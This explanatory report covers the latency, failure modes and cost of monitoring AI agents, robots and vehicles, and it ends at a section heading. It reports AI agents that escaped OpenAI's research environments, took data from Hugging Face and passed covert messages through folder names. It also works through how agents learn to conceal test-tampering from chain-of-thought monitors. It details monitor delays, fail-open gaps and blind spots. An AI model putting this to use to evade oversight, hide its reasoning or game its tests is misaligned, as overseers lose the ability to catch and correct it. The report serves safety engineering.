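OpenAI has since shortened the last part. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each research job has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system marks its ID as terminated, and the model produces no more output for it.

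The delay comes from a cache that helps the system handle a very large number of requests. Presumably the software reuses a recent permission for a short time, so an agent can continue until that permission expires. At 11 seconds per step, the agent could take about three more actions in 35 seconds. The delay matters little in an intrusion that lasts for days, but it is far too long to stop a deletion. Control Room also stops the model but not necessarily its programs, so a script the agent has already started may keep running.

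Designers also have to decide what happens when a check fails to run. Control Room denies every request if the service goes down. If the background model in LiveKit's observer fails, the software logs the error and the conversation continues without a check. Stopping everything loses working time. If a blocking monitor is unavailable 0.1% of the time, an agent that runs 24 hours a day loses about a minute and a half each day. Continuing loses no time, but the monitor catches nothing until the failure ends.

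### Holding only what can't be undone

A mixed design holds irreversible actions until they have been checked and lets reversible ones run during their checks. If a task has 20 actions that each need a 3-second check, blocking all of them adds 60 seconds. If only 4 are irreversible, blocking those adds 12 seconds, and the other 16 need not add any. Claude Code's auto mode makes a similar distinction by letting edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. Ellis describes a plan at OpenAI to check high-risk actions before they run, in addition to its review of whole sessions afterward.

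For a reversible action, letting it run first saves time if

chance of undoing it × time to undo it + time to prepare for undoing it < time spent waiting for the check

Suppose it takes half a second to save a copy of the files before an action, and two minutes to restore them and redo the work. If 1% of actions have to be undone, the average delay per action is 0.01 × 120 + 0.5 = 1.7 seconds, which is less than the wait for a blocking check that takes 3 seconds. If restoring the files and redoing the work takes ten minutes, the average rises to 6.5 seconds, so the blocking check is faster.

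Because few actions are harmful, most rollbacks would result from false positives and undo work that was fine. Software can pause the agent and ask for a second opinion before rolling anything back, but the pause adds delay.

Undoing an action also takes more work as time passes. After 3 seconds, the agent in the example is still waiting for its tool, so there is only one action to reverse. After 30 minutes, it has taken about 160 more steps, and someone has to work out which of them depended on the bad one. A slow monitor can therefore make a reversible action harder to undo, even though the agent never waited for the monitor.

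The cleanup at OpenAI gives some idea of the time and work involved. After taking the package service offline on July 5, the company revoked the agents' credentials, removed a shared password from new jobs and blocked the routes the agents had used. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet through a different flaw the next day. After the September escape, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened its security, according to ANI.

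Some of the damage can't be undone. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to replace exposed credentials, which stops anyone from using them again, but the agents had already downloaded four private code repositories.

It can be hard to tell in advance which actions are irreversible. A list of tool names isn't enough, because the same command line can rename a file or wipe a disk. And if a website republishes itself one minute after each change, an edit can be undone only within that minute, so a ten-second check is fast enough but a review at the end of the session comes too late.

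A harmful plan can also consist mostly of steps that are easy to undo. After OpenAI restricted the package service, the agents passed messages by creating folders in it whose names contained the messages. Creating a folder is easy to undo, so a rule that held only irreversible actions for review would have let them all through. A monitor would have had to read the folder names together to notice that the agents were sharing tools and coordinating their work. The messages accumulated over days, so an after-the-fact check had time to find them.

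## Robots and vehicles, which cannot wait for an answer

Most software agents can wait for a check to finish before acting because their files stay as they are in the meantime, but a moving car keeps going. If a monitor holds back the next steering command for 3 seconds, the car continues to follow the previous command, which may be more dangerous than the one under review.

A controller that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per decision. This is a hard deadline, meaning that a correct answer is useless if it arrives late. In one of the office experiments, the median time for a person to judge a request was 16.3 seconds, long enough to miss 815 of the controller's decisions. A reasoning monitor that takes 33 seconds would miss 1,650. Neither can approve each command, so engineers give the fast decisions to simple software and leave the decisions that can wait to people and reasoning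 models.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

The Simplex architecture lets an untrusted controller run a machine for as long as a trusted one could still rescue it. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, presented the idea in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) gives a short account of it. One controller performs well but is too complex for engineers to verify. The other performs worse, but engineers can verify that it keeps the machine safe. The system repeats four steps:

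1. The capable controller proposes a command.
2. The switching logic predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. It checks whether the simple controller could still recover from that state.
4. If so, the command runs. If not, the system rejects it and the simple controller takes over.

The check establishes only that the machine can still recover after the command, which a fast program can often calculate. Whether the command is a good one may be impossible to know in advance. The check has to evaluate the state after the command because switching controllers no longer helps once the machine is beyond recovery.

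Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the 777 should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The same design can work with a neural network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a system by Musau and colleagues in which the switching logic calculates the states a learned controller could reach in the near future, and hands control to a safety controller if any of those states is unsafe.

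The system loses performance because the simple controller limits what the more capable one may do. If the simple controller can only brake in a straight line, the system has to forbid any speed at which avoiding a crash would take a skillful swerve.

### Why a slow monitor has to brake earlier

Suppose a car travels at 20 meters a second (72 km/h) and can brake at 5 meters per second squared. It keeps moving at full speed until the monitor has an answer, and then it needs room to stop:

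distance needed = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

The second term, the braking distance, is 400 / 10 = 40 meters. A monitor with a 0.05-second delay adds 1 meter, so it can start responding when an obstacle is 41 meters away. A 1.5-second delay adds 30 meters, so the monitor must start responding at 70 meters. If it started at 41 meters, the car would have only 11 meters left when it began to brake and would hit the obstacle at about 61 km/h.

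A monitor that acts earlier also acts on more situations that would have resolved on their own. Suppose cars cross the road ahead of a vehicle, and each clears the lane when the vehicle is between 40 and 140 meters away, with every distance equally likely. If the monitor stops the vehicle whenever the gap falls below a set limit, each car that would have cleared the lane after that point causes a needless stop.

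| Monitor's delay | Distance at which it must act | Crossings that cause a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 41 m | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 70 m | 30% |
| 3 s | 100 m | 60% |

All three monitors see equally well, so the extra stops come from the delay alone. A smarter monitor could avoid some of them by predicting that a crossing car will clear the lane, but the longer its delay, the further ahead it has to predict. The car could also drive more slowly. At 51 km/h, the monitor with the 1.5-second delay could also wait until the crossing car is 41 meters away.

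### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which Lockheed Martin developed with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. It takes control when a disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilot is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

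According to Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, and should then maneuver the aircraft automatically. It doesn't ask for approval. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a case in which a student pilot had passed out, so nobody in the cockpit could have approved the maneuver. The F-16 rolled upright, pulled a 5-G climb and leveled off.

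This is close to Simplex with a human pilot as the capable but unverified controller. Air Force Magazine reports that the system made its first save during a steep attack run, acting "at the very last possible second". It can act that late because it reacts quickly. At 200 meters a second, each extra second of delay would force it to act 200 meters earlier along the flight path. It would then interrupt more of the low flying that pilots do on purpose, giving them a reason to switch it off.

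The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The latest confirmed save in that count was in July 2020. This is strong evidence that automatic intervention can work without approval. But the count leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and climbs that it started needlessly, so we can't calculate recall or a false positive rate from it.

### Keeping a fallback open while a slow model reasons

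The ground is easy to define as a danger, but recognizing other dangers, such as a landing pad with another drone on it or a roof on fire, takes some general knowledge. Language models have that knowledge but respond slowly. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) paired a slow model with a fast detector in a system called AESOP, described in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*.

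An object detector turns the drone's camera image into a short description. A small language model with 110 million parameters converts the description into a list of numbers, and the software compares the list with those from earlier, ordinary flights. If even the closest matches are too different, it raises an alarm. The two models together took 0.053 seconds on the drone's own computer. The alarm means only that the scene is unusual, so a large language model decides whether it is dangerous and, if so, which fallback to use, such as a second landing site.

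The drone can't stop in midair to wait for the answer unless its planner has allowed for that. At every step, the planner calculates a path to the goal and a recovery path to each fallback site. It requires all the recovery paths to begin with the same commands, for at least as long as the large model may take to answer. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared part, usually slowing down, and can still reach any of the sites when the answer arrives.

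In all 500 simulated flights, the drone reached the site that the large model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that searched for a recovery path only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. All three planners had the same information, so the difference comes from planning for the delay.

The 100% figure depends on the model answering in time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, but in hardware tests GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.1 seconds and GPT-4, reasoning step by step, averaged 18.9. At the simulated drone's average speed of 2.5 meters a second, the planner would have to keep every fallback reachable for 47 meters while it waited for GPT-4, instead of about 4. The figure also counts reaching the chosen site as a success even if the choice was wrong. In a separate test on written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings,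 GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

The fast detector has a similar trade-off between accuracy and speed. In simulated driving with perfect object descriptions, a version with 7 billion parameters caught 95% of the anomalies and the small version caught 69%, both with a 5% false positive rate. But on the drone's computer the larger version took 0.32 seconds, eleven times as long as the small one. A 5% false positive rate is also high for a monitor that runs ten times a second because, as with token-by-token checks, every reading is another chance for a false alarm, and each false alarm could slow the drone unnecessarily.

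*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that does the slow work before an alarm. During normal flight, one model marks possible landing sites in 5.8 seconds, and another takes between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds to list things that could go wrong, such as people nearby or high temperatures. The drone stores both results, so after an alarm it needs only 0.011 seconds to check a location against the list and 1.28 seconds to plan a safe path.

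Stored answers can go out of date, for example if someone walks onto the chosen roof. The quick check can catch this if the danger is on the list. On data from a walking robot at a construction site, the best version of the check caught 82% of unsafe scenes and flagged 2% of safe ones. Two other versions caught only 59% and 51% of unsafe scenes, so the check's accuracy depends heavily on the model it uses. OpenAI's o4-mini, prompted about each scene directly, caught all the unsafe scenes but flagged 30% of the safe ones.

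### Monitors for robots that run on large models

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Such a model usually plans several movements at once, which gives a monitor more time. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the model took 54 milliseconds to plan eight movements and the simulated robot took 400 milliseconds to carry them out. The paper's activation probe added 0.12 milliseconds.

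*SAFE* (2025) found that the internal activity of these models contains signs of failure that are similar across tasks, so a monitor can use them to make the robot stop, backtrack or ask for help. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler signal. It trains a probe on successful runs to estimate how much of the task remains, and the monitor raises an alarm if the estimated progress falls too far behind the usual schedule. The paper compares this monitor with a version of SAFE that keeps track of earlier steps, and with Robometer, a separate 4-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video. Each monitor's threshold was set to give 5% false positives.

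| Monitor | Time per check | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.026 ms | 19% | 64% |
| SAFE, with memory | 0.18 ms | 37% | 72% |
| Robometer, trained further on these tasks | 550 ms | 34% | 72% |
| Robometer, as released | 550 ms | 8% | 33% |

The progress probe runs about 20,000 times as fast as Robometer but doesn't catch failures sooner than the version of Robometer trained on the same tasks. In a 30-second task, half a second of computing matters much less than the 15 seconds or more that can pass before the robot falls visibly behind. A detector's design can also add delay. One of the two detectors in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm only after the robot's planned movements have been inconsistent for some time, so some of its alarms come late.

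The speed of the monitor should therefore match the speed of the failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) runs a fast check for erratic movements alongside a slow vision-language model that detects when a robot is moving steadily toward the wrong goal. The detector in *ReAP* (2026) falls between these in speed. It takes 9.72 milliseconds and was more accurate than Robometer in both settings where its developers compared them.

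A robot can also do harm while it is on schedule. On a real robot arm, the progress probe scored an average of 0.78 across six tasks, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.26 for pouring coffee beans without spilling, but 0.84 on that task when it was trained on other tasks instead. There were only 20 runs per task, so neither of the pouring scores is reliable.

Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm as a success only if it comes no later than the failure, which is the right test for a monitor meant to prevent harm. An alarm unrelated to failure would score roughly 20 out of 100 on their scale. On a real robot, their probe scored 47.6 on tasks it had trained on and 25.8 on new ones. They also set its threshold to guarantee a maximum false positive rate and a minimum share of early alarms. In simulation, both guarantees held on familiar tasks whenever the method issued them. On new tasks,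 the false positive limit held in only 40% to 86% of runs, depending on the target.

An early alarm is useful only if the system responds well to it. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) uses a probe to decide when to hand control from a small model to one about nine times as large. Unlike in Simplex, the fallback is the more complex controller, and nobody has verified it. In 700 simulated runs, the small model alone failed 646 times. Handing over on the probe's signal rescued 10.1% of those failures, compared with 4.6% when the larger model ran for the same share of steps without the signal. Timing the handover with the probe therefore more than doubled the number of rescues, but more than 80% of all runs still failed. Chen also cites work on language models in which a very accurate predictor lowered task success by 26 percentage points, because its interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

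### Remote help for driverless cars

People can still help a fast-moving machine if it doesn't depend on a quick answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the company's driverless cars request information from remote assistants. The assistants respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car can use or reject their advice.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If all the cars were on the road and each request took a minute, the assistants could keep up only if each car asked for help less than once every 43 minutes. Nobody outside the companies can check how close they are to this limit. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven operators that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often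 its assistants step in.

A message between a car and one of Waymo's US centers takes a median of about 150 milliseconds each way, compared with 250 for centers abroad. A round trip therefore takes about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, during which a car at 72 km/h travels 6 or 10 meters. If the remote assistant also takes 8 seconds to decide, the car travels another 160 meters, so the network delay is the smaller problem. The car has to be able to drive or stop safely without an answer.

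Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress it doesn't use remote driving. Some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, though Waymo says this has happened only in training. At that speed, a car moves about 27 centimeters during a 0.3-second delay, so the delay hardly matters.

The car also acts as a check on the person, because it can reject advice. All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office (2026) points to a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car that casts doubt on this.

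### What carries over to software agents

Simplex works for software when a program can check the result. Sha's example is sorting a list with a fast, unverified program and a slow, verified one. The system lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, change or delete them, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the job, so the final list is always correct.

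The methods for hiding a slow model's delay also work for software agents. An agent can make only reversible edits while it waits for a verdict, much as the drone keeps to the shared part of its recovery paths. Software agents also have an easier deadline, since most of them can stop.

The rule for when to intervene is harder to carry over to software agents. A car's stopping distance can be calculated from its speed and brakes, and the gap to an obstacle shrinks gradually, so a fast monitor can wait until the last safe moment. A software agent can go from harmless work to an irreversible deletion in one command, and no formula shows how close a task like "clean up old branches" is to a deletion the user didn't want.

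Physics alone can't establish that a robot is safe, because the equations of flight, for example, don't include whether a roof is on fire. Ganai and colleagues point out that formal safety methods need a precise model of the surroundings and a clear definition of failure.

Limits can work even when nobody can model what a person wants. Another of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that gives patients more painkiller when they press a button. Engineers can't verify the patient's judgment, but they can make the pump enforce a maximum dose. Similarly, a spending cap prevents an agent that makes payments from making a $10,000 mistake, but not from making a $40 purchase the user didn't want.

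## What oversight adds to the cost of training

A spending cap takes minutes to write and needs no examples, but a monitor that has to recognize many kinds of harmful action needs labeled examples, its own training run and repeated tests before it can be used. If developers also run the monitor while they train an agent, they pay for its computing on every practice attempt. When it raises an alarm, they may have to stop the training, which delays the agent and can leave expensive hardware idle.

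### Building the monitor

Building a monitor starts with examples that someone has labeled harmful or harmless. Fitting then adjusts the monitor's weights until its scores separate the two groups, and calibration sets the score above which the monitor raises a flag.

Kramár and colleagues trained Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks on only 3,175 prompts, of which 1,969 were attacks. Labeling the prompts would cost about $950 if one person spent 36 seconds on each at $30 an hour, or about $53,000 if two security experts each spent five minutes on every prompt at $100 an hour.

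The researchers list about 68,000 test prompts for choosing thresholds and measuring errors, 21 times as many as for training. A test set has to be large mainly because errors are rare. A monitor with a 0.1% false positive rate flags about one harmless prompt in 1,000, and a monitor with twice that rate flags about two, so 1,000 harmless prompts are too few to tell them apart. Some test data is also unusable. Of 2,147 long attack prompts, 1,711 were built around an attack already in the training set, which left 436 for a clean test.

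Training a probe on short prompts takes little compute. The researchers ran Gemini over the prompts once, saved its internal numbers from one layer, and trained the probes on those numbers. That training takes a small group of chips instead of the large installation that runs Gemini, so the researchers could train each design from 100 random starting points and keep the version that did best on separate validation data.

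Calibrating a monitor doesn't require retraining it, but can change its behavior as much as a new design would. Kramár and colleagues first counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as fifty times as bad as a missed attack, and their probes missed about 17% of short attacks. When they lowered the ratio to ten, the probes missed roughly half as many.

Long inputs made training more than ten times as expensive, mostly because moving data into the chips took so long. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, which take up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. If the 3,175 prompts average 500 tokens, the saved numbers from one layer come to 13 gigabytes. They fit in one chip's memory, so the software can load them once and go through them 1,000 times, as Google DeepMind did.

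An additional 1,000 inputs of 100,000 tokens each take up about 820 gigabytes. An H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the software has to load the data in pieces on every pass. A thousand passes would move 820 terabytes, which would take almost 23 hours at 10 gigabytes a second. The chips would be idle for most of that time.

Kramár and colleagues reduced the waiting by using smaller batches, which need fewer passes, and by writing their own loading software, which made the chips about five times as productive. Training on long inputs was still so expensive that they preferred to change the probe's design. Otherwise, they would have paid the extra cost for each of the 100 starting points and for every design they tried.

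A probe that reads every layer needs even more storage. With 32 layers, the long inputs in this example would take up 26 terabytes. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, whose probes read many layers, recommend recomputing the internal numbers during training instead of storing them. The large model then has to run again on each pass.

Developers must refit a probe when the agent's model changes, because the same internal numbers may no longer represent the same thing. They can keep the old labels, but they have to run the new model over the examples, then fit and calibrate the probe again. A monitor that reads only text doesn't depend on the agent's internals. But if the new agent misbehaves in new ways, both kinds of monitor need new labels. This upkeep matters especially during training, because the agent's model changes after every update.

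### When an automated overseer pays for itself

An automated overseer costs a lot to build but little to use, whereas a person costs little to set up but needs paying for every judgment. With *F* for the fixed cost of the automated overseer, *h* for the price of a human judgment and *a* for the price of an automated one, automation is cheaper when

number of judgments > *F* / (*h* − *a*)

Suppose that building and testing the overseer costs $20,000. A person who earns $30 an hour and takes 36 seconds per judgment costs 30 cents per judgment. An automated judgment costs 0.05 cents, close to the price of a check by the reasoning model in *AgentBouncer*. The overseer therefore saves 29.95 cents per judgment and pays for itself after about 67,000 judgments, which would take one person about 17 weeks of full-time work. For a million judgments, people would cost $300,000 and the overseer $20,500.

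Sending 2% of cases to a person adds only 0.6 cents per judgment, so it barely changes the break-even point. Frequent changes to the agent matter more. If the overseer needs a $5,000 refit every 50,000 judgments, that adds 10 cents to each judgment and raises the break-even point to about 100,000. If each change instead requires a complete $20,000 rebuild, rebuilding alone costs 40 cents per judgment, and the overseer never pays for itself.

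The formula also assumes that people and the automated overseer judge equally well. If the overseer misses one more harmful action per 10,000 judgments than people do, and each miss costs $1,000, that adds 10 cents to the cost of each automated judgment. If people miss more, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, automation's advantage grows.

Developers can use the same formula to choose between two automated overseers. A $20,000 probe that costs almost nothing to run breaks even with a general model rented at 0.05 cents per check only after 40 million checks. Few companies check that many actions with one agent, but a training run with a million practice attempts of 50 actions each produces 50 million actions. This is one reason the largest developers build their own probes.

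### From human judges to model judges

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a grader gives each one a score, called a reward. Training then makes behavior that earned high rewards more likely. In early work, researchers tried to reduce the hours people had to spend overseeing this process.

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn simple video games and blocked any action that would lead to what the paper defined as a catastrophe, such as the paddle reaching the bottom of the screen in Pong. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over. It prevented every catastrophe in the simple cases without slowing the agent's learning. In a harder case it only reduced their number, because the agent found situations that the classifier got wrong.

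Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method wouldn't scale to more difficult settings because it would take too much human labor. The person has to sit through all the harmless actions to see enough harmful ones:

human time = harmful examples needed / share of actions that are harmful × time per action

A person who judges one action per second would need about 14 hours to find 500 harmful examples for training a classifier if one action in 100 is harmful. If one in 100,000 is harmful, the search would take about 13,900 hours, or seven years of full-time work. Developers now seem to avoid most of this work by constructing harmful examples. In Google DeepMind's training set, 62% of the prompts were attacks, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic.

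Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, had people set the reward rather than block actions. People watched pairs of short clips of the agent and chose the better clip in each pair. A second model learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward for everything else, so people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's behavior. About 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

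Labeling a small sample of actions works well for judging common behavior, such as whether a movement looks like a backflip, but poorly for finding rare harm. If an agent takes 10 million actions and 100 of them are harmful, people would have to label 100,000 actions in a random 1% sample to find, on average, one harmful action.

The next step was to let a language model make the comparisons. *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a model's preference label cost less than a tenth as much as a person's. In its summarization tests, people liked the results of training on either kind of label about equally. The price gap has probably widened since. At the wage in the break-even example, a human judgment costs about 640 times as much as a check in *AgentBouncer*, though this ratio and the one in *RLAIF* come from different tasks.

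Much of the human work moves from judging the agent to checking whether the model judge is right, and people still have to write the criteria.

### How OpenAI watches its training runs

OpenAI monitors training with a cascade of models that check each other's alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the cascade into four layers, which NDTV Profit describes.

The first layer consists of activation probes, which OpenAI sets to flag as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Because OpenAI is still testing whether the probes recognize unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity they clear. If the probes clear a million pieces of activity, the next layer checks 50,000 of them. Finding five real problems in that sample would suggest that the probes missed about 100 in total. The sample is therefore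 useful mainly for estimating how many problems the probes miss, since it catches only about 5% of them.

The second layer is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, it starts the third layer, an investigating agent that can read the whole record and write and run code to test what happened. One kind of investigator looks for security problems that may need intervention, and another looks for behavior worth studying. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the record with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation before deciding whether to alert a person.

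Frontier training runs, which produce the company's most capable models, skip the probes and send all activity straight to the language model. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. Skipping them removes the risk that a probe wrongly clears something, but it takes much more computing. If the probes flagged 10% of activity, the language model would review that 10% plus a twentieth of the rest, or 14.5% in total. Without the probes, it reviews everything, about seven times as much.

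OpenAI could save money with a smaller reviewer, but recall would probably fall. Its monitors caught significantly more cases running on GPT-5.6 Sol than on Terra or Luna, two other models in the same series. OpenAI acknowledges that this comparison favors Sol, because it had tuned the monitors' instructions for that model. It hasn't published the detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate how much Sol improves recall.

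The monitoring also takes up people's time. At OpenAI, only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour, because there are too many false alarms to send every alert at night. Most other work has alerts only during office hours, and alerts for the company's internal coding agents are switched off. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time people, whereas people on call can sleep between alerts. Fewer false alarms would therefore let OpenAI cover more of its work at night without hiring more staff.

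### What the 20% covers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Inference is the computing a model uses to produce text and actions. In reinforcement learning, it includes the practice attempts but not the updates to the model that follow.

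Monitoring adds less than 20% to the computing for a whole training run, because the 20% applies only to practice attempts. If those use 60% of the run's computing, monitoring adds 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%. For a run that would otherwise occupy the company's chips for 100 days, that is equivalent to 12 more days of computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates the increase by applying the 20% to all computing during development, which also includes updates to models and other work that the monitors don't cover.

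The 20% overhead is about twenty times that of Anthropic's classifiers for Claude, but the two systems do different jobs. Anthropic's classifiers check chats for a few forbidden topics, while OpenAI's monitors check long sequences of actions for many kinds of misbehavior, and some carry out their own investigations.

The estimate may also be out of date. In August, OpenAI described a system in which probes ran on every token and decided what to escalate. In October, it said that frontier training runs skip the probes. If that was a change, it would raise the overhead for those runs unless OpenAI also made the reviewer cheaper.

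Monitoring also takes computing power away from other uses. In remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. OpenAI told The Register that it won't pass the monitoring costs directly to customers, but they may still be affected if monitoring slows research or delays the next model.

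Most of this monitoring runs alongside training, so the time lost comes mainly from alarms.

### When training stops

In OpenAI's August procedure, staff who can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false are expected to pause the activity. The time lost to false alarms is

share of time lost = false alarms per day × hours paused per alarm / 24

If two false alarms a day each stop a training run for half an hour, the run loses about 4% of its time. Pausing the run only when staff can't determine whether an alarm is false loses less time, but the suspicious activity continues while they investigate.

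The long training pauses of 2026 followed real incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing alone (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

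The second pause followed the September escape and lasted 11 days. It covered internal use of frontier models as well as training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The cost of such a pause depends on what the chips do in the meantime:

cost of a pause = chips × hours × price per chip-hour × share left idle + cost of the delay

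If a run uses 50,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, leaving them all idle for eleven days would cost $26.4 million. If 80% of the chips do other useful work during that time, the loss falls to $5.3 million. The delay may cost more than the idle chips if a competitor releases a better model first, but that cost is much harder to estimate.

OpenAI used the second pause for work it needed to do anyway. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI uses and mistakes in its own services. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Fixing it also helps companies with no connection to OpenAI.

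When a monitor pauses training over a false alarm, the lost time is a cost of monitoring. When the alarm is real, most of the cost comes from the weak isolation that let the agent escape, and without the monitor the escape might have lasted longer and cost more to clean up. A developer that counts every pause as a cost of monitoring has an incentive to make its monitors less sensitive.

Some delay is now part of OpenAI's normal process. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new requirements slow model releases. It also said that frontier training should take place without live internet access, so agents can't practice on real websites.

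### Rewarding a model for satisfying its monitor

A developer who already runs a monitor during training can reduce the reward whenever the monitor raises a flag, without paying for any more information. The model can then earn more reward either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't notice.

Suppose a coding agent solves 40% of its tasks honestly and earns 1 point for each. It can also cheat, such as by changing the tests so that they always pass, which earns a point every time. The developer deducts 1 point whenever the monitor catches it cheating. The monitor catches it 90% of the time if it writes "I'll change the tests" in its reasoning, but only 20% of the time if it leaves the plan out.

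| Behavior | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Open cheating | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Concealed cheating | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Under the penalty, concealed cheating earns the agent the most reward and open cheating the least, so training teaches the agent to hide its cheating. This makes the monitor the developer paid for less useful. Flags become rarer as training continues, and the developer may believe that the problem is going away even though the agent cheats just as often.

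*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers based part of an agent's reward on a monitor of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. A little of this training produced agents that were more capable and better behaved, but with too much, the agents kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. The paper recommends that developers accept a "monitorability tax" by giving up the gains from training on the chain of thought so that it stays informative.

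OpenAI currently follows this advice. When an attempt sets off one of its misalignment monitors, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data. Removing flagged attempts would also favor concealment. If the agent cheats 100 times and the monitor catches 90, deleting those 90 leaves 10 successful examples of cheating that the monitor missed.

The practice has an obvious drawback, because it lets training reward behavior that OpenAI knows is bad. In the table, cheating of either kind earns 1.0 without the penalty, compared with 0.4 for honest work. The developer therefore has to fix the task or its grading. If better tests reject 90% of the cheating solutions, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning, cheating earns only 0.1 on average and honest work earns the most.

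OpenAI recommends roughly this approach to other developers, according to The Indian Express. It advises them to use agents and people to clean up training tasks, to adjust graders so that they penalize attempts to exploit the test environment, and to keep the chain of thought hidden from automated graders. The reward then depends on a grader's assessment of what the agent did, and the monitor that reads the reasoning doesn't affect it.

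A grader that can't read the agent's reasoning will miss some cheating that the reasoning would have made obvious, so cleaning up tasks costs more than a simple penalty would. Agents can also learn to make their actions look acceptable to the grader, as the agent in *Trial without Error* found the classifier's mistakes. The separation protects only the chain of thought, but an agent is most likely to state its intentions plainly there.

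Even this protection may weaken as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) finds that models can do more without writing out their reasoning when they predict text better or have certain changes in their internal design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase models' control over what their written reasoning contains.

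These measures are indirect, as the paper acknowledges, and a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so. But both suggest that models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Developers would then have to rely more on actions, internal activity and network logs, which OpenAI's investigators already use. Reading a stated intention takes a single pass over the text, while reconstructing one from logs can take an investigating agent many steps, so monitoring overhead could rise even if computing gets cheaper.

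## When a weaker but faster monitor still adds safety

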